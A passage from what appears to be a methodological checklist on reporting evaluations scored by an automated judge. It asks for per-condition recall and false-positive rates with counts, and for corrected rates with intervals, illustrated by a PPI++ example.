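- Recall and the false-positive rate for each condition in the main comparison, with the counts behind them. A validation borrowed from another benchmark, as in SafeGen-Bench, can't supply these.
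- The reported and corrected rates side by side, with the name of the correction and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample. The ± values that Kumar and colleagues give for their main results, for example, cover variation between training runs but not the judge's errors.

The last item would take one line for the PPI++ example: "The judge flagged 13.5% of 1,000 videos. After correction with 200 blinded human labels, the rate is 10.2% (95% interval 7% to 13%)."
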